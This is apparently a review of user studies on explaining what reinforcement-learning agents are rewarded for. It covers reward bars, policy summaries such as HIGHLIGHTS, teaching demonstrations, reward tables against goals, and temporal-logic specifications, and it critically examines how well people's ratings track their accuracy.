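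The first study had 147 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and the analysis covered 115 of them, each of whom saw one type of material. The second had 50 participants, and the analysis covered 49, who saw every type except the plain situations. Participants watched four situations per agent and then said which of two rewards the agent prioritised, for example high speed or changing lanes. They also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

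| Material | Right answers, study 1 | Right answers, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected situations only | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

In both studies, people shown the combination got more answers right than those in any other condition (p = 0.002 or lower). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between conditions, and people who saw only the situations gave the highest average satisfaction rating despite getting the fewest answers right. Confidence did not follow accuracy either. In the first study, people shown alternative outcomes rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 and people shown the combination rated theirs at 4.03, although the combination group got about 50% more answers right.

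If each question in these studies offered two answers, guessing would score 50%, and only the combination of outcomes and bars did better than that. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe outcomes alone and bars alone as better than random, so the chance level is unclear. The comparison between groups does not depend on the chance level, but without it we cannot be sure how much people learned from either method alone.

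In the second study, participants rated their satisfaction with the three types of material almost equally, but when they ranked them, 57% put the alternative outcomes first and 53% put the combination last. They gave the fewest correct answers with the alternative outcomes and the most with the combination. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination demanded too much mental effort. One participant wrote, "The combination is too confusing for me", while another found the two together helpful and each on its own more confusing. Participants always saw the combination last, by which point they may have been tired or practised. The first study avoids this problem and found the same accuracy advantage for the combination.

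### Describing what the agent met in training

Reward decomposition requires designers to build the agent around it. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and train separate models beside it, one for each source of reward. These models, called influence predictors, learn from the agent's own experience by the rule

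U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rule uses the absolute value of the reward, so the predictor for a dangerous staircase gives high values near the stairs. When a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the system simulates both routes, averages each predictor's values along each one, and writes a sentence about the sources whose averages differ.

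Because the predictors are separate from the agent, they can be wrong about it. In a small grid world, their combined values predicted the agent's action 72% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% in situations where a reward or a danger had the strongest influence.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the sentences on 81 people recruited through Prolific. An agent had to reach a green square past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after the participant had answered, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn. After each of the three rounds, one group read a sentence that named the dangerous shape. The other three groups saw, respectively, a heat map of the agent's estimates for each square, the average Q-value of each route (9.85 against 9.69, for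 instance), and only the correct answer.

Of the people who read the sentences, 85.71% got both later predictions right, compared with 66.67% of those shown Q-values, 63.16% of those shown heat maps and 55% of those shown only the answer. Guessing would give 25%. Only the difference between the sentence and answer-only groups was statistically significant. The paper's abstract, however, states that people predicted better with the sentences than with other standard types of explanation.

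That claim goes beyond the evidence, but so does the conclusion that the explanations work equally well. The percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people with the sentences and 14 of 21 with Q-values. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from the sentences doing 6 percentage points worse to 44 points better. A study this small could easily miss a large advantage, so "no significant difference" here leaves open whether one explanation works better.

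On five-point scales, people rated the sentences more satisfying than heat maps (3.71 against 2.63) and more complete (3.62 against 2.42). They also found the sentences easier to understand (4.38) than heat maps (3.00) or Q-values (3.28). Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no significant advantage in ratings over the group that saw only the answer. The sentences clearly improved accuracy over no explanation and ratings over other explanations, but no single comparison in this study establishes both gains.

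About 89% of participants who described their explanation as useful got both predictions right. This figure may overstate the relation between perceived usefulness and accuracy, because it pools the groups and because participants had already seen the correct answers when they completed the final survey.

### A picture of the world the agent needed

The newest of these studies, by much the same team, is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Its agent has a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which takes the action the user wanted and the situation it would have led to, and generates an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. The user can then change the world, even if she can't retrain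 the agent. With the delivery robot, she might ask her colleague to step into an office.

The agent made coffee by a fictional recipe in a game-like world. Singh and colleagues trained it to depend on one exact layout, then moved, removed or blocked objects so that it failed. They recruited 70 people on Prolific. All watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, and 37 also saw the generated image for each snapshot. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

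People with the images found the cause 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the 33 people without them. The advantage was significant in all four scenarios. In the hardest one, where someone had removed an object that the recipe didn't need, 27% succeeded with the images and 3% without. People with the images were also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.0036), trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.034) and reported a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They did not take longer to complete the task.

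This is the clearest case here of ratings and accuracy rising together. It also shows that extra material need not burden people. With the Ms. Pacman pictures, users had to infer a strategy from several altered screens, and with the combined driving explanations they had to interpret a graph and a video. In this case, users could compare two images and look for the missing object, which left them little to infer.

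The test covers less than the others because participants diagnosed a change in the agent's surroundings and were not asked what the agent was rewarded for or what it would do next. Someone could spot that the microwave had moved without learning anything about the agent's objective except that the agent makes coffee.

### Ratings and accuracy side by side

In the table below, "higher" and "lower" refer to statistically significant differences unless the entry says otherwise. "No clear difference" means only that the researchers did not detect one. For example, Amitai and colleagues' first study had about 30 people in each group. If their satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about half a point either way, so the study could have missed a modest drop in satisfaction.

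| Study | Comparison | Accuracy | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | New counterfactual pictures against none | Higher for strategy; no clear difference in choosing an agent | Lower satisfaction (inferred from p = 0.996) |
| Huber and colleagues | Older counterfactual pictures against none | Probably higher for strategy (inferred from p = 0.953); no clear difference in choosing an agent | Lower satisfaction |
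| Gajcin and Dusparic | Reachable counterfactuals against GANterfactual-RL's | Higher for prediction; no clear difference in choosing an agent | Higher for usefulness, detail and completeness; no clear difference in trustworthiness, reliability or actionability |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reward bars and saliency maps against neither | Higher for descriptions; mixed for prediction | None reported |
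| Septon and colleagues | Reward bars against none | Higher | No clear difference in satisfaction |
| Amitai and colleagues | Bars and alternative outcomes against situations only | Higher | No clear difference in satisfaction |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Sentences about experience against the answer alone | Higher | No significant difference reported |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Sentences about experience against heat maps | No clear difference (23 points higher in the sample) | Higher for satisfaction, completeness and ease of understanding |
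| Singh and colleagues | Images of the expected world against none | Higher for causes of failure | Higher for satisfaction and trust |

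## Summaries and demonstrations of behaviour

Anyone who explains single decisions must first choose which ones to explain. A delivery robot makes hundreds of turns a week, and most would teach a user very little. Policy summaries and teaching demonstrations focus on this choice. An algorithm picks a few stretches of behaviour, usually without giving reasons, and the user watches them and infers the rest.

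### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used way of making policy summaries, in 2018. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes summaries in text, still uses it as the baseline in its user study. HIGHLIGHTS scores a state s by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions a available to the agent, and the Q-values are the agent's own estimates of future reward. A state scores highly when the agent expects much less reward from the worst action than from the best one.

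Suppose the delivery robot reaches the same junction on three different days:

| Situation | Q, direct corridor (10 steps) | Q, detour (12 steps) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the corridor | −10 | −12 | 2 |
| One colleague, beside one step of the route | −13 | −12 | 1 |
| A crowd, beside all ten steps | −40 | −12 | 28 |

If the summary has room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS picks the crowd and the empty corridor. Each clip also includes the steps just before and after the chosen moment, because a viewer would learn little from a single frame.

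The robot might then meet a second crowd, beside nine of the ten steps, which would score 25. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the empty corridor with this crowd, and the user would watch two nearly identical clips. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the clip that most resembles it. Because the second crowd scores 25 and the first scores 28, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the second crowd and keeps the empty corridor.

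Neither version shows the user the corridor with one colleague. It scores lowest because the two routes are almost equally good under the robot's objective, but she would learn more from it than from the crowd about how the robot trades speed against distance from people.

### Important moments against likely ones

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn more from seeing important moments of an agent's play than typical ones. They trained three agents to play Pacman. The first received the game's usual points, the second was rewarded only for power pills, and the third received the usual points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it. From 10,000 recorded steps of each agent's play, they made two kinds of summary with five clips each. One sampled moments at random, so it mostly showed situations that the agent met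 often, and the other used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select important moments. Both hid the score.

This game allows nine actions, and two of the three agents had largely ignored some of them, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. The researchers therefore had to change the formula to subtract the second-highest Q-value instead. But "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing, so a moment when both are safe and every other move is fatal can still score close to zero.

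The 133 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. About half of those shown each kind of summary also saw saliency maps, which coloured the most influential parts of the screen green.

In the strategy task, participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and chose up to three of six objects that mattered most to it. They gained a point for each object related to the agent's goal and lost half a point or a point for each wrong one. Pacman was a correct choice for every agent because all three relied on his position. In the comparison task, participants saw the agents in pairs, chose which one should play on their behalf and earned a bonus if they picked the higher scorer. After each task, they rated their satisfaction on five-point items, including one on whether the videos gave them an idea of the agents' strategies.

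| Summary | Object score, all three agents | Satisfaction, strategy task | Right choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 1.50 | 3.17 | 54% |
| Likely states with saliency maps | 0.73 | 3.12 | 65% |
| Important states | 2.50 | 3.63 | 70% |
| Important states with saliency maps | 2.55 | 3.52 | 71% |

Showing people important states raised both their accuracy and their satisfaction in the strategy task. Without saliency maps, people who saw these states scored a point higher (p = 0.008) and were more satisfied (p = 0.021). Both differences were also significant when saliency maps were included (p = 0.00003 for the score and p = 0.035 for satisfaction). People who saw important states also identified the agents' goals, such as power pills and blue ghosts, more often.

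In the comparison task, people who saw likely states without saliency maps did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw important states instead chose more accurately (p = 0.014), but the two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly. When both groups had saliency maps, neither their choices nor their satisfaction differed significantly. The evidence that ratings and accuracy rise together therefore comes only from the other task.

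In the strategy task, people who saw important states without maps picked the right objects, but they more often gave reasons that an independent coder classed as unjustified. This pattern did not appear in the comparison task.

### What the saliency maps added

The method behind the maps traces the Q-value of the agent's chosen action back through the neural network to the pixels, assigning credit at each layer to the neurons that contributed. Huber and colleagues used a selective version that follows only the strongest contributor through most of the image-processing layers, so that the maps would highlight less of the screen. The maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, as they should if they reflect what the agent learned. But the maps hardly differed between actions.

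Adding the maps did not raise satisfaction in either task. The comparison is imperfect because the average for people with maps also included their rating of the green highlighting.

The maps' effect on accuracy depended on the clips. When the clips showed important states, the maps made almost no difference to the object score or to the choice between agents. When the clips showed likely states, the maps may have helped people choose between agents (p = 0.062), but the object score fell by half. The researchers tested only whether the maps raised the object score (p = 0.965). A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, so the maps may have misled people whose clips were already uninformative.

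Among people who saw important states, those with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, scoring 2.13 against 1.50 (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from saying that the agent attended to the area around Pacman. That answer earned a point for every agent, and the maps showed this attention directly, so the gain mainly indicates that people could read the maps.

Many participants made little use of the highlighting. Fewer than a third of the justifications in the strategy task mentioned it, and one person wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much." In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread across the screen, although that agent had not yet learned what to attend to. These results led Septon and colleagues to combine summaries with reward bars instead.

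### How a demonstration rules out rival objectives

HIGHLIGHTS selects clips without modelling how people learn from them. Other methods choose demonstrations by modelling the viewer as inferring the reward from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). These methods assume that the viewer already knows which features matter and needs to learn only their weights.

Let w be a set of weights that the viewer considers possible. Let μ be the feature totals for the route the robot took, and μ′ the totals for a route it could have taken instead. If the robot chose the best route under w, then

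w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

In the delivery example, suppose each step costs 1 and passing a person adds a cost of p. The robot takes the 12-step detour past nobody instead of the 10-step corridor past one colleague. The detour must cost no more than the corridor, so 12 ≤ 10 + p, which rules out every p below 2. If the robot later takes the corridor past a colleague to avoid a 14-step detour, then 10 + p ≤ 14, which rules out every p above 4.

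In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) measure how informative a demonstration is by the range of weights that would produce it. The smaller the range, the more an ideal learner would gain. They also use the range to measure the difficulty of test questions, since a route that few weights would produce is hard to predict without knowing the weights well. People's scores fell as this measure of difficulty rose, from 89% on easy questions to 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones.

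### Teaching the car's driving style

Huang and colleagues doubted that people could match an ideal learner, which discards an objective as soon as a single trip contradicts it, even slightly. In their driving simulation, one well-chosen example was enough for an ideal learner to discard every wrong candidate. They compared this example with examples chosen for several kinds of less exact learner. The most successful examples were those chosen for a learner that discards an objective only when it would have produced a visibly different path.

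In the first comparison, in 2017, 161 of the 191 people recruited passed an attention check. Examples chosen for this less exact learner taught them better than the single ideal example did (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than trips in random traffic (p = 0.23). The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with the results (r = 0.03).

Huang and colleagues then looked at which examples each person had seen. In each kind of traffic scene the car had two strategies, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. People who had seen only one strategy did worse on the other than people who had seen neither. They seemed to conclude that the car would always do what it had done in the clip. When the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, people did better than with random trips (p = 0.049), though the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct this comparison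 for the number of tests they ran.

Accuracy and confidence are hard to separate in these results. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and that number was added to their score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Someone with three right and three wrong answers, all rated 7, would average 0, but would average 3 if they had rated the wrong ones 1. A group could therefore score higher by being less confident in its wrong answers, without getting more right. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their understanding or how informative the examples were, so the study cannot show whether people who saw only one strategy felt well taught.

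### Informative demonstrations that people rated as uninformative

In 2021, Lee and colleagues recruited 162 people on Prolific for two experiments with three simple grid games, one about a delivery robot and mud. Plain shapes replaced the objects so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mud. Participants watched demonstrations, rated them, and then tried to enter the best route in six new layouts for each game.

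The first experiment, with 54 people, compared demonstrations that would give an ideal learner low, medium or the maximum possible information. Participants got 67%, 65% and 61% of routes right, with no significant difference. The more information the demonstrations held in theory, the less informative people rated them (ρ = −0.28, p = 0.04). Here the ratings were a better guide than the theory, since the demonstrations that were most informative in theory taught people no more than the others. Each person saw only two or three demonstrations per game, which may be too few for people who learn by repetition.

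In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Half saw uncluttered scenes that changed as little as possible from one to the next, so that a new patch of mud would stand out as the reason for a new route. The others saw cluttered scenes with little in common. The uncluttered scenes raised accuracy on hard questions from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001) but made no significant difference on easier ones. Despite this gain, people who saw the uncluttered scenes reported more mental effort (p = 0.03) and more puzzlement (p = 0.02), and did not rate them significantly more informative.

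Lee and colleagues suspect that the questions were too open. One participant, explaining an effort rating, mentioned having to remember that you can quit at any time. But both groups answered the same questions, so open wording alone doesn't explain why the better-taught group reported more effort. People who noticed a pattern may also have realised they had to make sense of it.

Some participants were not thinking about weights. One described weighing up what was "worth it or not in the game", but another described memorising the patterns in each level and matching the movements. Someone who does this can predict what the robot will do in a familiar corridor without any belief about its objective.

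The same team's next study, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took account of what people already expected. After watching a clip of the robot avoiding mud, a viewer may think that it will always avoid mud. The system looks for a trip that would contradict this belief, such as one where the robot drives through the mud. In an experiment with 216 people, the researchers compared these surprising demonstrations with ones chosen by the older method. Both sets would have left an ideal learner equally certain about the weights.

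People who saw the surprising demonstrations got 44% of hard questions right, against 37% for the others (p = 0.048). On easy questions they got 83% right, against 90% (p = 0.002). They reported more mental effort (p = 0.03), but their ratings of informativeness did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). Overall scores did not differ significantly either, so neither measure showed that the demonstrations helped with hard questions and hurt with easy ones. The researchers suggest that the first few clips may have differed too much from what people expected.

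One response is to check what the learner has understood before choosing the next demonstration. In the loop Narayan describes, a learner watches demonstrations and then enters the route she thinks the robot would take. If she is wrong, she sees the robot's route beside her own. In 2024 Lee and colleagues used learners' answers to update an estimate of each person's beliefs, then chose further demonstrations based on that estimate. This cut the regret in learners' test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward a learner's route would lose compared with the best route. A learner who sends the delivery robot straight past one colleague has a regret of 1, while one who sends it through the crowd has a regret of 28.

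### Can a clear clip leave the objective open?

A smooth clip might feel complete to a user while leaving several objectives equally possible. When the robot takes two extra steps to avoid ten steps beside a crowd, the user can conclude only that 10p is at least 2, so p, the penalty for each step beside the crowd, is at least 0.2. A robot with a weak preference for avoiding people and one that would take a very long detour to avoid them would both produce this clip. The empty-corridor clip adds nothing, since both robots would go straight. The two clips that HIGHLIGHTS selected therefore leave almost every trade-off open, and the clip it left out would have raised the lower limit on p to 2.

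The HIGHLIGHTS selection may still be good, depending on what the user needs to know. A user who thinks the robot cares only about speed would learn otherwise from the crowd clip. Huber and colleagues asked which objects mattered to each agent, which important moments revealed well, but not how much of one reward an agent would give up for another. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), HIGHLIGHTS summaries can look alike for agents of very different ability if those agents act alike in the most important moments. One-sided selections can also mislead. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who saw only agents' worst or rarest moments could conclude that all the agents failed equally.

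The evidence on whether ambiguous clips feel complete is mixed. The most direct support comes from the first of Lee and colleagues' 2021 experiments, in which people gave higher ratings to demonstrations that left more weights possible. In Huang and colleagues' study, people who had seen only one of the car's strategies also seemed to assume it was the only one. But the uncluttered scenes puzzled people more, even though they should have been the easiest to follow. In the Pacman study, people were more satisfied with the summaries that taught them more.

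Ambiguity also did not always reduce accuracy. People who saw the least informative demonstrations predicted routes about as well as the other participants, and many of the objectives they had not ruled out would have produced the same routes in easy layouts. Accuracy would fall at junctions where those objectives lead to different routes.

These experiments did not ask people whether a different objective could explain what they had seen. A researcher could show someone the crowd clip, ask how well they understand the robot, and then ask which of four values of p the clip rules out. Designers can also supply the missing information directly. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) combines demonstrations with direct communication of the reward.

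## Stating the objective outright

The delivery robot's designers could tell the user what its trade-off is instead of choosing clips that narrow it down. They would still have to decide how to express it.

| Form | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Goal | The parcel is at the door. |
| Reward table | Each step: −1. Each step beside a person: a further −3. |
| Simplified description | Steps beside people cost a lot. Other steps cost little. |
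| Logical formula | F[0,14] at_door ∧ G[0,14] ¬beside_person |

The formula requires the robot to reach the door within 14 steps and not to be beside a person at any of those steps. This is stricter than the reward table, which allows the robot to pass someone when the detour is long. Only the table lets the user work out how long a detour the robot will accept.

The goal would not correct her mistake, because it fits her belief that the robot cares only about speed. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If a shorter route leads to the same final state, no goal can make the longer route optimal, because the best plan for a goal is the shortest one. Some reward function can, as long as the longer route never visits a state twice. The proof uses a reward table of all zeros, which makes every route equally good.

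### Predicting from a goal or a table

Rani and colleagues also tested how well people read the two forms. They recruited 15 people on Prolific and showed them three simulated tasks. A robot moved a suitcase around a workspace, another stacked blocks, and a self-driving car had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. A goal listed the facts that had to be true at the end. A reward table gave points for taking an action while a fact was true, for example 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The reward for action a in state s adds up the entries for every fact f that is true in that state:

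R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a)

Participants first watched a demonstration of how each form works. They then read a goal or a table, watched three videos and picked the video that matched. Each participant did this for all three tasks with both forms, which gave 45 answers per form.

Participants gave 42 correct answers with goals (93.33%) and 41 with rewards (91.11%). They took about as long with either form (83 and 91 seconds on average), and their ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly. But 86.67% said goals were easier to predict from, and 80% found them more intuitive.

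Participants may have preferred goals because the reward tables took slightly more effort. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated their effort at 5.8 with goals and 6.8 with rewards (p = 0.048). Preferring goals also does not mean that they thought they had misunderstood the tables. But a designer who asked only which form people preferred would have expected a difference in accuracy, and the study found none.

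The study could easily have missed a gap. Even if all 90 answers were independent, the two-point difference would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, and they were not, since each person gave six. Scores were above 90%, compared with 33% for guessing, so hardly anyone had room to do better with one form than with the other. The videos also spared participants much of the planning. Someone who sees both of the delivery robot's routes only has to add up the points for each, 13 and 12. With a blank map, they would first have to think of the detour. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that nothing in these worlds happened by chance. They suspect that larger worlds would reveal difficulties that these did not.

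### Writing an objective

Another 15 people did the reverse. They watched a robot complete a task and wrote an objective that would produce what they saw, once as a goal and once as a reward table. This resembles goal identification, except that people had to write the objective instead of picking it from a list. In this first study, people wrote a correct reward table in 46.67% of cases and a correct goal in 17.78%, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier.

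The most common mistake was to include facts in the goal that were true only temporarily. In one video, the robot picks up a suitcase, carries it and puts it down, so "the robot is holding the suitcase" is false at the end and should not be part of the goal. In a reward table, however, points for holding the suitcase along the way can be harmless.

The scoring also favoured rewards somewhat. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, but a reward table that allowed the right behaviour counted as correct even if it also allowed other behaviour. Four of the 21 correct tables did this. Without them, rewards would still lead by 38% to 18%.

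Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups to find out where the difference came from. In the first, they added animations to the videos to highlight facts as they became false. The five participants wrote 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 tables correctly. In the second, 15 people did only the suitcase task and gave one score to each fact instead of scoring combinations of facts and actions. They got 10 of 15 right with each form.

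The first follow-up suggests that people had been able to write goals all along but had lost track of which facts were still true. Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that including actions had helped people write reward tables. Yet 67% of the tables were correct in that follow-up, which left out actions, compared with 47% in the first study, which included them. The two figures are not directly comparable because the follow-up used one task instead of three, so the effect of including actions is still unclear.

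People's opinions did not follow these changes in accuracy. In the first study, 86.67% found goals easier to specify. The workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, also asked people to rate their own performance from 0 to 20:

| Study | People | Right, goals | Right, rewards | Own performance, goals | Own performance, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, original videos | 15 | 18% | 47% | 14.2 | 10.2 |
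| Writing, animated facts | 5 | 73% | 67% | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Writing, one score per fact | 15 | 67% | 67% | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Predicting | 15 | 93% | 91% | 17.3 | 15.4 |

Rani and colleagues do not say whether a high rating on the performance scale is good or bad. They describe 0 as the lowest workload on every scale, which could mean that a high rating is bad. But the people who predicted behaviour were nearly always right and gave the highest ratings, so a high rating probably means that people thought they had done well.

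On that reading, people in the first study felt more successful with goals, even though they answered correctly less than half as often with them. In all four studies, people rated their performance about two to four points higher with goals, whether they had given fewer, about as many or exactly as many correct answers with them. The difference in ratings was significant each time (p = 0.03 or lower). Three of those tests treated each person's three tasks as if three different people had done them, which makes the p-values too small. The study with one score per fact avoids this problem because each person did only one task, and its difference was still significant (p = 0.013).

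In the first study, people took almost twice as long to write a reward table (149 seconds versus 82), and it required more thought. They may have judged their performance by how smoothly the work went. In a pilot, three people tried the task aloud, and one said of the reward version, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this."

### How much of the reward to show

A real robot may have dozens of features, and a table listing them all could overwhelm readers. In their 2021 plan for an experiment, Sanneman and Shah proposed comparing the full reward function with two shorter versions. One shows only some of the features. The other, an abstraction, combines several features into one, as the simplified description of the delivery robot does. They expected demonstrations and other explanations based on behaviour to work better than any of these in complex settings.

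In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) found that people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew. Direct information about the full reward function still worked well at every level of complexity, and abstractions supported understanding better than the remaining approaches. Complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload, while abstractions were associated with a lower workload and more favourable subjective assessments in the most complex settings. Designers who relied on users' opinions might therefore choose the abstraction even where the full function taught people at least as much.

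In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports further experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents they worked with. Across these experiments she found the same tension between complete information and workload. She also found that tests of reward understanding fall into two groups, one about features and weights and the other about the resulting behaviour.

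Abstractions differ in quality, and a method called the information bottleneck makes the differences measurable. Suppose the delivery robot also dislikes wet floors and takes extra care around people on crutches, so that four equally common kinds of step cost it 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. A designer could show users each cost or only the average for a group of steps:

| What the user sees | Complexity | Distortion |
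|---|---|---|
| All four costs | 2 bits | 0 |
| Cheap steps (average 1.5) and costly steps (average 5) | 1 bit | 0.63 |
| Ordinary and crutches (average 3.5), wet floor and people (average 3) | 1 bit | 3.63 |
| One average for everything (3.25) | 0 bits | 3.69 |

Complexity measures how much the description distinguishes between kinds of step. Distortion is the average squared error that someone makes by taking the group's average as the true cost. The third description is as complex as the second but almost as uninformative as a single average. The information bottleneck looks for groups that maximize

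I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where X is the kind of step, Y its reward and Z the group it belongs to. I measures shared information in bits, and a larger β favours simpler descriptions.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used this method in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* to test whether distortion predicts understanding and complexity predicts workload. In one experiment, 51 people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. In some grids the reward fell steadily with distance from one square, and in others it was random. Each map divided the grid into between one and eight regions, and the researchers deliberately based some maps on irrelevant groupings. After excluding six people, they analysed two scores.

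For the first, participants ranked the squares by importance. The score divides the number of pairwise comparisons that a participant shares with the true ranking by the number that appear in either. If the delivery robot cares most about crutches, then about other people, then about wet floors, a user who swaps the last two shares two comparisons out of four and scores 0.5. For the second, participants drew the best path:

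path score = 1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

Both scores fell as distortion rose. The correlation between distortion and the ranking score was −0.83 in the random grid and −0.97 in the regular one; for the path score, it was −0.68 and −0.63. Workload rose with complexity in the random grid (ρ = 0.53), but the relation was not significant in the regular one (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.13). When the researchers combined the grids and allowed for differences between individuals, all these relations were significant.

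The ranking result is less surprising than its size suggests, because participants could see the map while they answered, and nobody can correctly rank two squares that have the same value on it. The path score has a different weakness, which is that a user with a basic misunderstanding can still score high. If the delivery robot loses 12 points on the best route and 40 on the worst, a user who sends it straight past a colleague and loses 13 points scores 0.96.

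A second experiment with 47 people replaced squares with colours. The robot collected coloured samples, and a colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained. Rankings again got worse as distortion rose, though the correlations were weaker (−0.47 and −0.40). Path scores showed no significant relation to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues point out that some people found the best path by luck even with useless maps. Participants also had to look up each colour on one chart and then plan on another, whereas in the first experiment the map lay over the grid where they drew the path.

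In both experiments, people reported a higher workload when the maps showed finer distinctions, but they understood the reward better only when those distinctions matched it. A designer therefore cannot judge from workload ratings alone whether the finer distinctions improved understanding. Sanneman and colleagues also asked participants whether they were satisfied with their performance and whether they found the regions confusing, but report no results from these questions.

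### Checking a formula

Engineers can also use temporal logic to state what a robot must do, with symbols for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) along with time limits. Many papers describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. They found that nobody other than each paper's own authors had tried to interpret its formulas.

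Siu and colleagues therefore tested 62 people. They recruited members of the public through a university participant pool and emailed research groups that work with formal logic. Thirteen participants rated themselves familiar with the subject. Participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for each right answer.

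Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants judged specifications valid more often than not, even when the specifications allowed a loss. The task itself may encourage this. Suppose the delivery robot's specification is only F[0,14] at_door, and the user has to say whether it keeps the robot away from people. If she pictures a sensible route around her colleague, the specification seems fine. To see the problem, she has to look for a bad route that the formula also permits.

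Notation seems to have been a smaller obstacle. Siu and colleagues showed specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Length and nesting made no significant difference either. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (ρ = 0.28). Siu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which computer scientists trained in a formal language reverted to everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things.

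After each case, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Siu and colleagues averaged each person's ratings separately for right and wrong answers and found that people were more confident when right (p = 0.005), but by only 0.09 standard deviations. The test compares each person's two averages, so it can detect a difference that is consistent but too small to be useful. A supervisor who sent back every specification a colleague felt unsure about would catch hardly more errors than one who picked specifications at random.

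Siu and colleagues also describe participants as overconfident, particularly those familiar with formal methods. This finding depends on how one converts a five-point rating into an expected score, unlike the finding that confidence only weakly distinguished correct from incorrect answers. If experts are both somewhat more accurate and more overconfident, their confidence is a poor reason to skip a check.

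These results look very different from the 91% that Rani and colleagues found for reward tables, but the tasks were also different. Rani and colleagues asked participants to find one behaviour that fitted an objective, while Siu and colleagues' participants had to rule out every behaviour that would fit the specification and still fail. Rani and colleagues also used small worlds and showed the candidate behaviours in videos. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether reward tables are clearer than formulas. The difference between the tasks matters more for users, because someone who approves a robot for a whole building has to consider trips she hasn't seen.

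### Saying what the robot has yet to learn

A robot still learning its objective from a user can state which part it is unsure of. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Asking Smarter Questions* with 12 people and a simulated robot arm that carried a mug of coffee. Participants knew the objective and had to teach the robot to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Earlier demonstrations had left the robot unsure about either the laptop or the person. For each task, it then showed participants ten pairs of movements and asked which movement in each pair they preferred. In half the conditions, a short explanation first named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked participants to focus on it.

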